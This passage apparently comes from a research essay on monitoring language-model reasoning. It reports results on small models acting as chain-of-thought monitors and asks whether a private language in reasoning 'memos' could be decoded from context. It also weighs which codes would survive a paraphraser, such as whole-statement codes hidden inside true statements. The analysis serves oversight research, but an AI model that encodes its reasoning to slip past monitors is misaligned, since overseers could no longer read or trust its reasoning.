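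Roytburg and colleagues then used small models as monitors to judge whether chains of thought were correct. In mathematics, the monitors' error warnings were more reliable for models whose reasoning was more useful, with correlations of about 0.9 for one monitor. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers took length into account, probably because the monitors did not know enough science to check the facts. The correlations are across 12 models, and the readers were other models rather than people.

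As far as anyone knows, none of this reasoning was in a private language. The small models struggled because steps were missing or because they lacked the necessary knowledge. The same gaps would make deciphering harder, since a reader must be able to work out what the next step should be before using it to infer the meaning of an unknown word. A stronger reader would help, but developers may trust it less.

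### Whether memos would be easier to understand

According to the memo proposal, context should make any foreign language in the memos easier to understand. This is probably right compared with latent reasoning, because memos contain discrete words that a reader can count, compare and replace, and every memo comes with a problem, a previous step and a next step. Andreas and colleagues showed that people can also translate vectors to some extent, but in the car game the translations preserved very little of the meaning.

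The prediction depends on what kind of language develops. If the model gives a few dozen words stable private meanings, the memos should provide plenty of evidence for working out those meanings. Such a language would also look odd enough to attract attention. But a paraphraser can disrupt this kind of language.

The features that would protect a private language from paraphrasing would also make it harder to understand from context. A code made of whole statements would be more likely to survive paraphrasing, but its dictionary could be very long, and a statement might recur too rarely for anyone to work out its private meaning. The reader would also have to suspect that true and relevant statements, about triangles for example, stood for something else.
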